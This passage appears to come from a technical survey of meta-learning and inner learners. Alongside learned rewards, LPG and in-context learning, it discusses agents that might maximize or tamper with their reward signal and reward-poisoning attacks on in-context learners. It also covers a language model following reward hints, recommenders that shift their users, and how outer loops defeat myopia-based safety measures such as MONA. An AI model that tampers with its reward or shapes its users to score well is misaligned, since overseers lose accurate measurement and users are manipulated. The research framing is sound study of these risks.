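This is ordinary least squares, so it can fit a reward that never occurred in training if the features can express it. The same network also has a reward-following mode that works like RL², and the designers choose which mode to use.

In one test, an agent had to reach a hidden goal while a wind blew from an unknown direction. Training included every wind direction but excluded goals in the upper-left quarter of the map. On the excluded goals, MetaBFM's inference mode did much better than an RL²-style agent. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training lifetimes lasted only three. On familiar goals, the reward-following mode nearly matched the RL²-style agent.

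In another test, agents trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker's body and surroundings, but were rewarded only for walking forward. When Grigsby and colleagues rewarded walking backward or crouching instead, the RL²-style agent failed to follow the new reward. Because the reward had never varied in training, the agent had learned a fixed habit like those that Lange and Sprekeler studied. MetaBFM adapted to the new rewards in its inference mode, but did noticeably worse on the trained reward than in its reward-following mode. As with weight updates, picking the better mode requires knowing whether the task is familiar.

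MetaBFM handled unfamiliar rewards better than unfamiliar behaviour. It failed on Meta-World's five held-out manipulation tasks in both modes. But when it was given a new reward for moving the gripper to a hidden target, which needs only movements it had already learned, its inference mode kept improving well beyond the two episodes of its training lifetimes. METTA's success on held-out families doesn't directly contradict MetaBFM's failure, because MetaBFM used a different version of the simulator and started from demonstrations recorded during another agent's training.

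### Training on every program

Instead of repairing the learner, designers can try to leave nothing outside the training distribution. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, pursued this idea to its limit by training networks on the output of random computer programs. Their ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

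$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. Short programs count most, but every program counts. The fair coin would be no problem for this predictor, because a short program can describe a fair coin as easily as a biased one.

Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because some programs run forever, but running random programs produces samples from it. The best predictor for a mixture of tasks is the Bayesian one, so perfect training on these samples would yield an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues used programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network on outputs of up to 256 symbols.

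Larger networks predicted better, and what they learned transferred to some extent. Transformers trained on program output did somewhat better than guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The researchers don't claim that the networks are universal predictors. Because random programs rarely produce anything people care about, they changed the sampling to yield 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that this preserves universality as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing.

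Li and Teng's bound limits what this approach can guarantee. A universal prior gives a task a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program, so the worst-case error of an approximate predictor grows like $K+\eta\,2^{K}$. For a task that needs 20 bits and a training-loss gap of $\eta=0.1$, the second term is about 100,000. The distribution includes every computable task, but most have so little weight that even a nearly perfect training loss guarantees almost nothing about them. Li and Teng's result on moderate shifts therefore supports mixing program output with real data from the tasks that matter.

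Training on a wide range of tasks also doesn't ensure that a learner works on lifetimes longer than those it trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers failed, even on the kinds of source they had trained on, while LSTMs did better. The transformers' adaptation had broken down, and a false assumption about the source can't explain this, because the source was familiar and the extra symbols only added evidence.

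## What objective does the inner learner pursue?

A learner can adapt well to an unfamiliar task and still pursue an inner objective that its designers didn't want. With a learned optimizer, designers supply this objective themselves. In a learned reward function or update rule, the objective is learned but readable, and in a memory-based learner it is implicit in the weights.

### The best reward for a limited learner

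Evolution selects animals for fitness, which is roughly their reproductive success, but an animal learns during its life from internal rewards such as the pleasure of eating. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which internal rewards would lead to the most fitness. Researchers now call this the *optimal reward problem*:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\bigl[F(h_{A,r,E})\bigr].$$

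Here $A$ is a learning agent, $E$ is an environment drawn from the task distribution, and $h_{A,r,E}$ is the full history of $A$ learning in $E$ with the reward function $r$. The function $F$ scores that history for fitness, so $F$ is the outer objective and $r$ is the inner one.

An agent that could work out the best plan immediately would do best with fitness itself as its reward. A real learner starts out ignorant and has a limited lifetime, so a different reward may lead it to more fitness.

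In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating makes it not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step. The corners change between lifetimes. The agent learns where to go by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action leads to. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depend only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards per step:

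| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step when it is thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had such a penalty. Under a fitness-based reward, a drink helps only when the agent reaches the food, which is at least five steps away, and at least 41% of the time the agent gets thirsty again before it arrives. With the penalty, the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks. The size of the penalty also matters. A drink spares the agent 0.04 for about ten steps, or 0.4, slightly less than it gains from a meal. Some other reward functions favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agents drank a lot and ate too little.

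In another experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, but there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so fitness stayed at zero whatever the agents did. The best reward function still made opening a box slightly rewarding, so agents practised it and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward started learning only then. If food never appeared, the best reward function would presumably keep agents opening empty boxes for their whole lives. Like a pseudo-aligned objective, it matches fitness only in the kind of environment it was selected for.

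### Learning a reward across lifetimes

Trying every reward function is feasible only when a few numbers define it. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a recurrent network with weights $\eta$ as the reward function and trained it by gradient descent. In each lifetime, a new agent starts with random policy weights $\theta_0$ on a new task $\mathcal T$ and learns only from the network's rewards. The outer objective is the true reward $r$ that the agent collects over its lifetime:

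$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\mathcal T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_{t+1}\right],\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_t).$$

$J_\eta(\theta)$ is the reward a policy with weights $\theta$ can expect from the network during an episode. The true reward never trains the policy directly, but the network receives it as an input, along with the rest of the lifetime's history. An exact outer gradient would require backpropagation through thousands of policy updates, so Zheng and colleagues truncated the backpropagation and trained a separate network to estimate the true reward still to come. This estimate accounts for some of the long-term effects that truncation leaves out.

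The learned reward encoded a strategy for exploring. In a set of rooms with an invisible goal, it rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going back there. Two hand-designed curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

In a different task, the true values of the objects varied between lifetimes, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always collects C averages 0.25 per episode, while one that knows the better of A and C averages about 0.40. The learned reward led agents to collect A and C in different episodes and then return to the better one, and it discouraged collecting B throughout. The agents had no memory of their own between episodes, so the reward network carried the information.

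When objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the network started giving negative rewards for collecting the better object a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's choices less certain, and it recovered faster after the swap. The inner objective worked against the task's current reward but helped the agent over its whole lifetime.

The reward function also helped kinds of agents it had not trained with: agents whose controls were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that learned by Q-learning, which the outer loop had not used. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward captures what an agent should do, while a trained policy captures how to do it. RL² performed better with the original controls because it didn't have to learn to move from scratch, but it did badly once they were reversed.

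These were small grid worlds. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, tried the idea on simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, where each variation moves the goal or the starting position. At test time, their reward network received only a signal of success or failure. Agents trained on its rewards for 4,000 steps succeeded more often than agents trained on detailed hand-written rewards. However, the network had access to the detailed rewards through the outer objective, and the results come from only three training runs per task.

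### Learning the whole update rule

A reward function leaves the rest of the learning algorithm in place. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced more of it with a system called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Besides a policy, each agent has a second output, $y$, a list of 30 numbers whose meaning nobody specifies. An LSTM reads a stretch of the agent's experience backward and produces two targets, $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$. The agent's weights then move in the direction

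$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\bigr)\right].$$

In the first term, $\hat\pi$ determines whether the action $a$ in state $s$ becomes more or less likely. The second term moves the agent's predictions towards $\hat y$, where $\alpha_y$ is a step size and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The predictions are useless at first, and they help only if the outer loop finds something worth predicting and a way to use it in setting later targets.

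Reinforcement learning algorithms usually rely on a *value function*, an estimate of future reward that a researcher has defined. LPG learned something similar without being given that definition. Its predictions were large near rewarding places and spread from there to neighbouring ones. A small network trained to recover the true values from these predictions was almost as accurate as a standard value-learning method. The predictions also contained values for shorter time horizons, which the standard method's single number did not capture. Results were much worse when the researchers supplied an ordinary value function and let the outer loop learn only the policy update.

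The outer loop trained LPG on just 15 toy environments. Agents trained with it on Atari reached superhuman scores on 14 games, although LPG was worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. LPG receives the rewards, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions, but never the screen or the list of possible actions, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

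DiscoRL, the 2025 system from Google DeepMind, scales up this approach. Its meta-network also sets the loss for both the policy and a set of predictions with no preset meaning. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) found that the predictions came to anticipate events such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices would be. They trained one version on Atari and another on Atari plus the two collections used to test the first. They also tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and training on more varied and complex environments made it stronger.

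An agent trained with LPG or DiscoRL has a precisely defined inner objective, because anyone can compute its targets at every step. Interpreting the targets is harder, and for LPG it took a separate experiment.

All these systems benefit from having different inner and outer objectives. The outer objective specifies what the designers want, and the inner one gives a particular learner useful feedback as it learns. The best reward therefore depends on both the goal and the learner $A$, and it may change if the learner becomes more capable or has a longer lifetime. The transfer to Q-learning agents shows that a learned reward can still work when the learner changes somewhat, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test it on much stronger learners.

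### Three readings of an RL² agent

Zheng and colleagues note that their system can be seen as a form of RL² in which the policy's weights act as the memory and the policy-gradient step updates that memory. An ordinary RL² agent has no separate reward function to examine.

The agent does receive its last reward as an input, and Wang and colleagues trained the weights to maximize the sum of the observed rewards. It is tempting to conclude that the frozen agent tries to maximize them too. But the outer loop only selects weights that lead to high-scoring behaviour, and at least three kinds of agent could produce it:

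- A *signal maximizer* predicts how its actions will affect the reward input and chooses the ones that make it largest.
- A *task inferrer* uses the reward input as evidence about which task it faces, then does what worked on that task in training.
- An agent with *conditional habits* has learned responses to particular situations, such as staying with a machine after a win, and represents neither a task nor a goal.

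All three agents behave identically in the earlier example of two pulls on mirror-image machines. Suppose the left machine pays on the first pull. The signal maximizer stays because another coin is now more likely there. The task inferrer concludes that the left machine is probably the good one, and stays because playing the good machine worked in training. The third agent stays out of habit. All three switch after a loss and average 1.18 coins.

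The same holds for longer lifetimes. A Bayes-optimal agent must choose a best action after every history that can occur in training, so optimal agents of all three kinds can differ only in how they break ties. Further training on the same tasks can't distinguish them. The difference would matter if an agent could interfere with the source of its reward input, because a signal maximizer would then have a reason to do so.

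### Changing the reward signal

An experimenter could freeze the agent's weights and change its reward input while leaving the true payouts alone. In the two-machine casino, the obvious changes would not distinguish the three kinds of agent. If the input is reversed, so that the agent sees a 1 for no coin and a 0 for a coin, its inputs are the same as in an ordinary lifetime with the machines swapped. Any network that plays optimally will therefore choose the wrong machine and earn only 0.82 true coins on average. If the input is always 0, every pull looks like a loss, and all three agents keep switching between the machines. All three readings therefore predict the chance-level performance that Wang and colleagues saw without the reward input.

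A useful test needs a task where the agent has other evidence about what to do. Suppose an agent has trained on mazes that it visits several times each, with a visible target and a reward of 1 for reaching it. In testing, it finds the target on the first visit, and then the experimenter changes something. In the simplest case, the three agents would behave as follows.

| Change after the first visit | Signal maximizer | Task inferrer | Conditional habits |
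|---|---|---|---|
| Reward input is always 0 | Loses interest in the target | Returns to the target | Repeats its old route |
| Reward input is −1 at the target | Avoids the target | Returns to the target | Repeats its old route |
| A floor tile raises the reward input but gives no true reward | Stays on the tile | Walks past the tile | Walks past the tile |
| A wall blocks the old route; rewards are normal | Finds another route | Finds another route | Gets stuck |

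Real results would be harder to interpret. The reward input is also evidence about the task, so a task inferrer that receives a 0 on arrival might conclude that the real target is elsewhere and leave. The experimenter could make the target unmistakable, but then the agent wouldn't need the reward input, and training might produce a network that ignores it. Finding that such a network isn't a signal maximizer would reveal little about agents that depend on the signal. The test for habits also couldn't distinguish a task inferrer from an agent with habits for every possible blockage, since both would behave the same way.

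### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have separated all three readings in an RL² agent. The closest is a simulation by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), which used an RL² agent as a model of the brain's prefrontal cortex. It imitated an experiment that artificially blocked or triggered dopamine signals in rats. The agent chose between a safe arm that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky arm that gave 4 with probability 0.125 in some lifetimes and 0.5 in others. It made five forced pulls of each arm and then 20 free ones. The part of the network that chose actions received the *reward prediction error* instead of the reward, meaning the difference between the reward and what another part of the network had predicted.

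The researchers froze the weights and altered this input by subtracting 4 after a win on the risky arm, subtracting 1 after a safe payout, or adding 1 after a miss on the risky arm. As in the rats, the agent's choices followed the altered signal. It chose the risky arm less often in the first case and more often in the other two, although the true payouts hadn't changed.

The first change can't separate the readings, because a win minus 4 looks like a miss, and all three agents would act as if the risky arm rarely paid. The other two changes are more informative because they produce signals that never occurred in training. The safe arm always paid 1 in training, so an agent that only wanted to know which kind of lifetime it was in could ignore a change there and count wins on the risky arm. But the agent's preference shifted. Adding 1 after each miss also raises the risky arm's apparent average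 payout in the bad lifetimes from 0.5 to 1.375, above the safe arm's 1. The shift fits the signal-maximizing reading best, but it would also occur if the agent inferred the type of lifetime from a running average of the signal instead of counting wins, or if it had learned a habit of avoiding whatever had just brought a low signal.

Results on unfamiliar tasks point the other way for some agents. In Grigsby and colleagues' walker experiment, the agent that had learned only to walk forward didn't follow the new rewards, as a competent signal maximizer would have. Still, the agent might have been unable to find the new movements, and its behavior doesn't show whether it was failing to maximize the new rewards or pursuing a different objective.

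Language models allow a different test, because experimenters can describe the reward in words. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* measured how often a model would output an odd number when a hint gave it an incentive to do so. The model followed the hint when the number was a "reward", but not when it was something to avoid, such as a "cost" or a "loss", so it wasn't simply following any obvious hint. It also followed the hint when the field had a related name, such as "score" or "grade", and a version from late in reinforcement learning did so more often than an earlier version or the released version of OpenAI's o3. However, this is a weak test of the readings, since a model could learn to comply with anything that resembles a grading rule without caring about the grade.

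Designers can also make the readings differ during training, so that the outer loop selects between them. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer that sees rewards which an attacker has sometimes altered, while its score depends on the true ones. In their bandit tasks, the attacker adds a fixed amount $\phi_i$ to the payout of arm $i$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps, so an arm with true average $\mu_i$ appears to pay

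$$\mu_i+\varepsilon\phi_i.$$

Suppose the two machines pay 0.8 and 0.2 on average, and the attacker adds 2 to the worse machine's payout on 40% of the steps. The worse machine then appears to pay 1.0 on average, so a signal maximizer will choose it. A task inferrer trained against such attackers can learn that payouts of 2 or 3 are fake and disregard them.

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the attackers alongside the transformer, one per task, to lower its true reward without changing the payouts too much. The transformer learned from supervised examples to predict the best action for the true task, so its training directly favoured task inference. Against learned attackers, it outperformed both standard bandit algorithms and those designed to withstand corrupted rewards. Its robustness carried over to attackers that adapt to its behaviour and to tasks with more than one state. The transformer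 isn't an RL² agent, but RL² training could create similar pressure if the outer loop scored the true reward while the agent's input was sometimes false.

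## Can the outer loop favour behaviour that the learner's own loss ignores?

With learned rewards, designers use the outer loop to make an agent do better over its whole lifetime. In other systems, they rely on the learner being short-sighted. If its loss counts only the present step, training gives it no direct reason to influence what it will face later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer loop can remove this safeguard, even if it is the kind normally used only to tune a learning rate.

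### A recommender that changes its users

Suppose a news site's recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts which article each visitor will click. Its score can rise because it predicts better or because its visitors become easier to predict, for instance when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. Here, the shift can affect who visits or what a given visitor likes to click. Snowy roads also change the inputs of a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the predictor doesn't cause the snow.

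Such shifts are sometimes the goal. A collision alarm that works well, for example, prevents the crashes it predicts. The shifts are a problem when the designers wanted accurate predictions about the existing users and got different users instead.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise. A recommender that learns from each click separately can have a hidden incentive to drive users away, because no update depends on how a recommendation affected later visitors.

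### Two objectives for one learner

The outer loop in most of the experiments is *population-based training* (PBT). It trains several learners in parallel. After every *interval* of $T$ inner steps, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the weights, so PBT selects among behaviours as well as settings.

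To find out whether PBT reveals hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test, which they call a *unit test* after the short checks that programmers run on pieces of code. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

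Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step and 1 less on the next. Cooperating therefore stands for any behaviour that gives up something now to get better inputs later. The designers want a short-sighted learner, so the learner passes if it defects.

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner cooperates, and let $c_t$ be 1 if its previous action was to cooperate and 0 if not. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discount of 0, so it counts only the current reward and takes $c_t$ as given. PBT scores each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. By then the previous action was the learner's own, so $c_t$ is 1 with probability $p$, provided the policy has hardly changed between the two steps. The expected rewards are

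$$J_{\text{inner}}(p)=c_t-\tfrac12-\tfrac12p,\qquad J_{\text{outer}}(p)=p-\tfrac12-\tfrac12p=\tfrac12p-\tfrac12.$$

Both formulas give the reward for only a single step. Yet as $p$ rises, the inner objective falls and the outer objective rises.

### Selection, step by step

For example, PBT might run selection every ten steps on five learners, one that always cooperates and four that always defect. On the tenth step the cooperator earns 0 and the defectors earn −0.5 each, so PBT replaces a defector with a copy of the cooperator. The copy earns −1 on its first step, because the previous action in its environment was a defection, but it earns 0 by the end of the next interval. If nothing else changed, all five would cooperate after four rounds of selection. But the inner loop pushes every learner towards defection, so the result depends on whether selection or the inner loop works faster.

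Cooperation can also survive when PBT selects after every step. Krueger and colleagues sketch a case with no inner loop, in which five learners are cooperating and one switches to defecting. The table shows the payoffs from that point on.

| Step | First learner | Second learner | Other three | What selection does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies the first over the second |
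| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies the second over the first (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over the first |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over the first (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over the second |

A defector gets a higher reward for one step because it cooperated on the step before, so PBT copies it. The defector and its copy then get lower rewards because of their own earlier defections, and selection removes them. By step 7 every agent is cooperating and getting a reward of 0 again.

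### What the tests found

Learners almost never failed the test without PBT, but often failed it with PBT and a large population. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found more cooperation in larger ones, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. Shorter intervals between PBT steps also led to more cooperation. They shorten the horizon over which PBT compares learners, but they also give PBT more chances to select and the inner loop less time to undo the selection.

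The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so predicting 0 for both minimizes its expected error on the current step. If its second prediction is above 0.5, however, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step instead of having variance $\sigma^2$. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's error, so it lowers the total error in the long run whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent kept the second prediction low, while PBT often raised it.

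With an interval of one step, PBT can't reward planning ahead, so Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates 80% of the time has probably just cooperated, which puts it in a favourable situation. It averages −0.1 per step, while one that cooperates 20% of the time averages −0.4. PBT attributes this advantage to the current policy, although an earlier step created it.

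To separate the effect of the outer loop's type from that of a longer horizon, another experiment replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximized the sum of the last $T$ rewards. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. A longer horizon is thus enough to produce cooperation, and so is a sufficiently powerful outer loop of a different kind.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

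The correlation can do the same without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with the discount set to 0. Here the learner keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and picks the action with the higher average, except that it chooses at random 10% of the time. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the learner would defect.

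But the learner mostly repeats itself. After a stretch of cooperation, it earns 0.5 for each occasional random defection, and its average reward for defecting climbs until it switches to defecting. Each further defection then earns −0.5, so the average drops and the learner returns to cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. In the other 20 it settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though nobody has proved that it lasts forever.

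Krueger and colleagues started these runs with the previous action set to cooperation and gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and receiving a reward of −0.5. Without this help, the learner always learned to defect. The result proves that a discount of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning goes wrong in practice.

### The simulated news site

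The news-site simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender, a small network that learns to predict clicks, picks the top article. The user then clicks an article according to their interests. Afterwards, the user type's loyalty goes up or down by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. Its interest in that article goes up by 0.003, and then the program rescales the type's interests.

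Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained under PBT, which selected on accuracy every ten steps and copied recommenders without changing their settings. They ran this comparison 20 times. Accuracy rose faster with PBT. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. In a typical run, a single user type made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

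Faster drift might just be a side effect of better predictions, so they also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, PBT caused less shift than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. This is weaker evidence than the unit tests. The simulation makes users drift under any recommender, and the drift itself can raise accuracy, which makes it hard to hold accuracy fixed in a meaningful way. The pattern also held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

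### Moving the learners around

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, so when a learner improves its environment, the next learner in that copy benefits instead.

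In the earlier example with one cooperator and four defectors, the cooperator now always arrives where a defector has just been, and it earns −1. The defector that follows it earns 0.5, and the other three earn −0.5. PBT replaces the cooperator with a copy of the defector that earned 0.5.

Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method failed in the news simulation, where it had no significant effect on the drift under PBT and mainly made learning harder without PBT. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site grow apart, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next. The method also assumes that the copies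 don't affect one another, but copies of a real site would share the same public.

### Did the outer objective simply ask for it?

One can read the PBT result as an ordinary case of a badly chosen objective. $J_{\text{outer}}$ is highest when the learner always cooperates, and PBT selected for that. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is an outer alignment problem, because the score didn't capture what the designers wanted. The title of the 2019 workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, also suggests this reading. Nor can an inner goal explain the result, because the learner in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, so it can't represent or plan for the future.

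This reading seems right but incomplete. A designer who inspected the score could easily miss the problem, because PBT used the same one-step reward as the inner loop. The long-term incentive appeared because PBT compared learners that had each shaped their own situation, though nobody had written that incentive down as an objective. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. The reading also doesn't cover the Q-learning runs, which had no outer objective that could have rewarded cooperation.

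Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, defines the *intuitive episode* as the stretch of time that designers regard as one unit, such as a chess game or a conversation. He defines the *incentivized episode* as the stretch over which training actually penalizes a model for failing to optimize. In the unit test, the designers intended an episode of one step, and the outer loop made the incentivized episode longer. In an example Carlsmith credits to the alignment researcher Mark Xu, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and then the designers keep the agent that did best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this selection would favour doing so.

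He also thinks that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. That is plausible for large models, because PBT can only choose among the learners it has, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight. A thousand random starting points cover almost every policy that a single number can describe, but only a negligible share of the policies available to a language model. Researchers also form an outer loop when they try several algorithms and keep the best one, and Carlsmith considers this loop weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model.

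### Outer loops on language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a model in parallel by reinforcement learning, copied weights from strong learners to weak ones, and varied the training settings. On four sets of reasoning and tool-use tasks, this beat eight independent runs with the same compute. They didn't test for hidden incentives. They selected on fixed validation problems, which a learner can't make easier by its earlier behaviour, so the mechanism in the unit test has little opportunity to operate. It would have more if a company chose between chatbots by the reactions of users who had already talked to them for weeks.

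The finding also matters for proposals to use short-sighted training as a safety measure. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward an agent only for its current step and for an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. They prove that this removes the incentive to control later states. The incentive returned when the overseer's judgement depended on the step's actual later results. The proof is about the reward for each step, so it wouldn't apply if engineers trained several such agents and kept the one with the best final results.

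Nobody appears to have published a replication of the unit tests on a large modern model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* later proposed having language models play the prisoner's dilemma against their own past and future actions, to check whether they act to influence what they face next. But the test was built for learning algorithms, so a finished model needs to be given the goal somehow. If the goal is in the prompt, the model could cooperate because of the wording or because it is imitating people in its training text. Cooperation would be more worrying in a model fine-tuned on immediate rewards, but the 2020 paper is probably in the model's training data, and a capable model might recognize the test.

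## Do similar inner learners appear in networks trained only to predict?

Most of the inner learners described so far exist because someone designed the training to produce them. In the main phase of a language model's training, the outer loop scores the model only on how well it predicts the next piece of text. Yet with its weights fixed, a trained model that reads a few English words with their French translations will often translate the next one, and more examples usually help. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. They also use the term for networks like those of Raventós and colleagues, which were trained only on examples and answers. Experiments on those networks can show what a transformer is able to learn, but not what training on text prediction produces.

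### One attention layer and one gradient step

Transformers move information between positions in their input by *attention*. Each earlier position $i$ supplies a list of numbers called a key, $k_i$, and another called a value, $v_i$. The current position supplies a query, $q$. A *linear* attention layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q).$$

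(Standard transformers first pass the matches through the *softmax* function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.)

Now suppose the input contains examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and then a new $x_q$ with no answer. A learner could fit a rule $y=w\cdot x$ by gradient descent on the squared error:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=-\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

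At $w=0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_ix_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $w_1=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$w_1\cdot x_q=\sum_i \eta y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

This is exactly the attention formula with $x_i$ as the keys, $x_q$ as the query and $\eta y_i$ as the values.

For example, suppose the hidden rule is $y=2a-b$ for an input $(a,b)$, and the examples are $(1,0)\to2$, $(0,1)\to-1$ and $(1,1)\to1$. The query $(2,1)$ has matches of 2, 1 and 3 with these examples. With $\eta=1/3$, attention returns $(2\cdot2-1\cdot1+3\cdot1)/3=2$. One step of gradient descent moves $w$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which also predicts 2. The true answer is 3, and a second step would bring the prediction to about 2.33.

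*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reverse result, that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as linear attention over all its training data, plus a term for its starting weights. "A step of gradient descent" and "a sum of past answers weighted by similarity" can therefore describe the same arithmetic. Calling a layer's computation gradient descent doesn't imply that the layer compares candidate rules.

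Training does find this solution when the task calls for it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that a single linear attention layer, trained on a stream of new regression tasks, matched the error of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one such step is the best this kind of layer can do on the standard version of the problem, though this is partly because of how the inputs are distributed.

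The outer loop can also improve on the plain step. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, study a layer that predicts from

$$\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i\Bigr)^{\!\top}W\,x_q,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that training adjusts. Their tasks have inputs with $d$ dimensions, but only $k$ of these ever matter, and the same $k$ matter in every task. They prove that after enough tasks the layer needs a number of examples that grows with $k$ and not with $d$, because $W$ has stored which directions to look at. A learner that saw only the new task would need a number that grows with $d$.

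### Fitting a rule in order to predict

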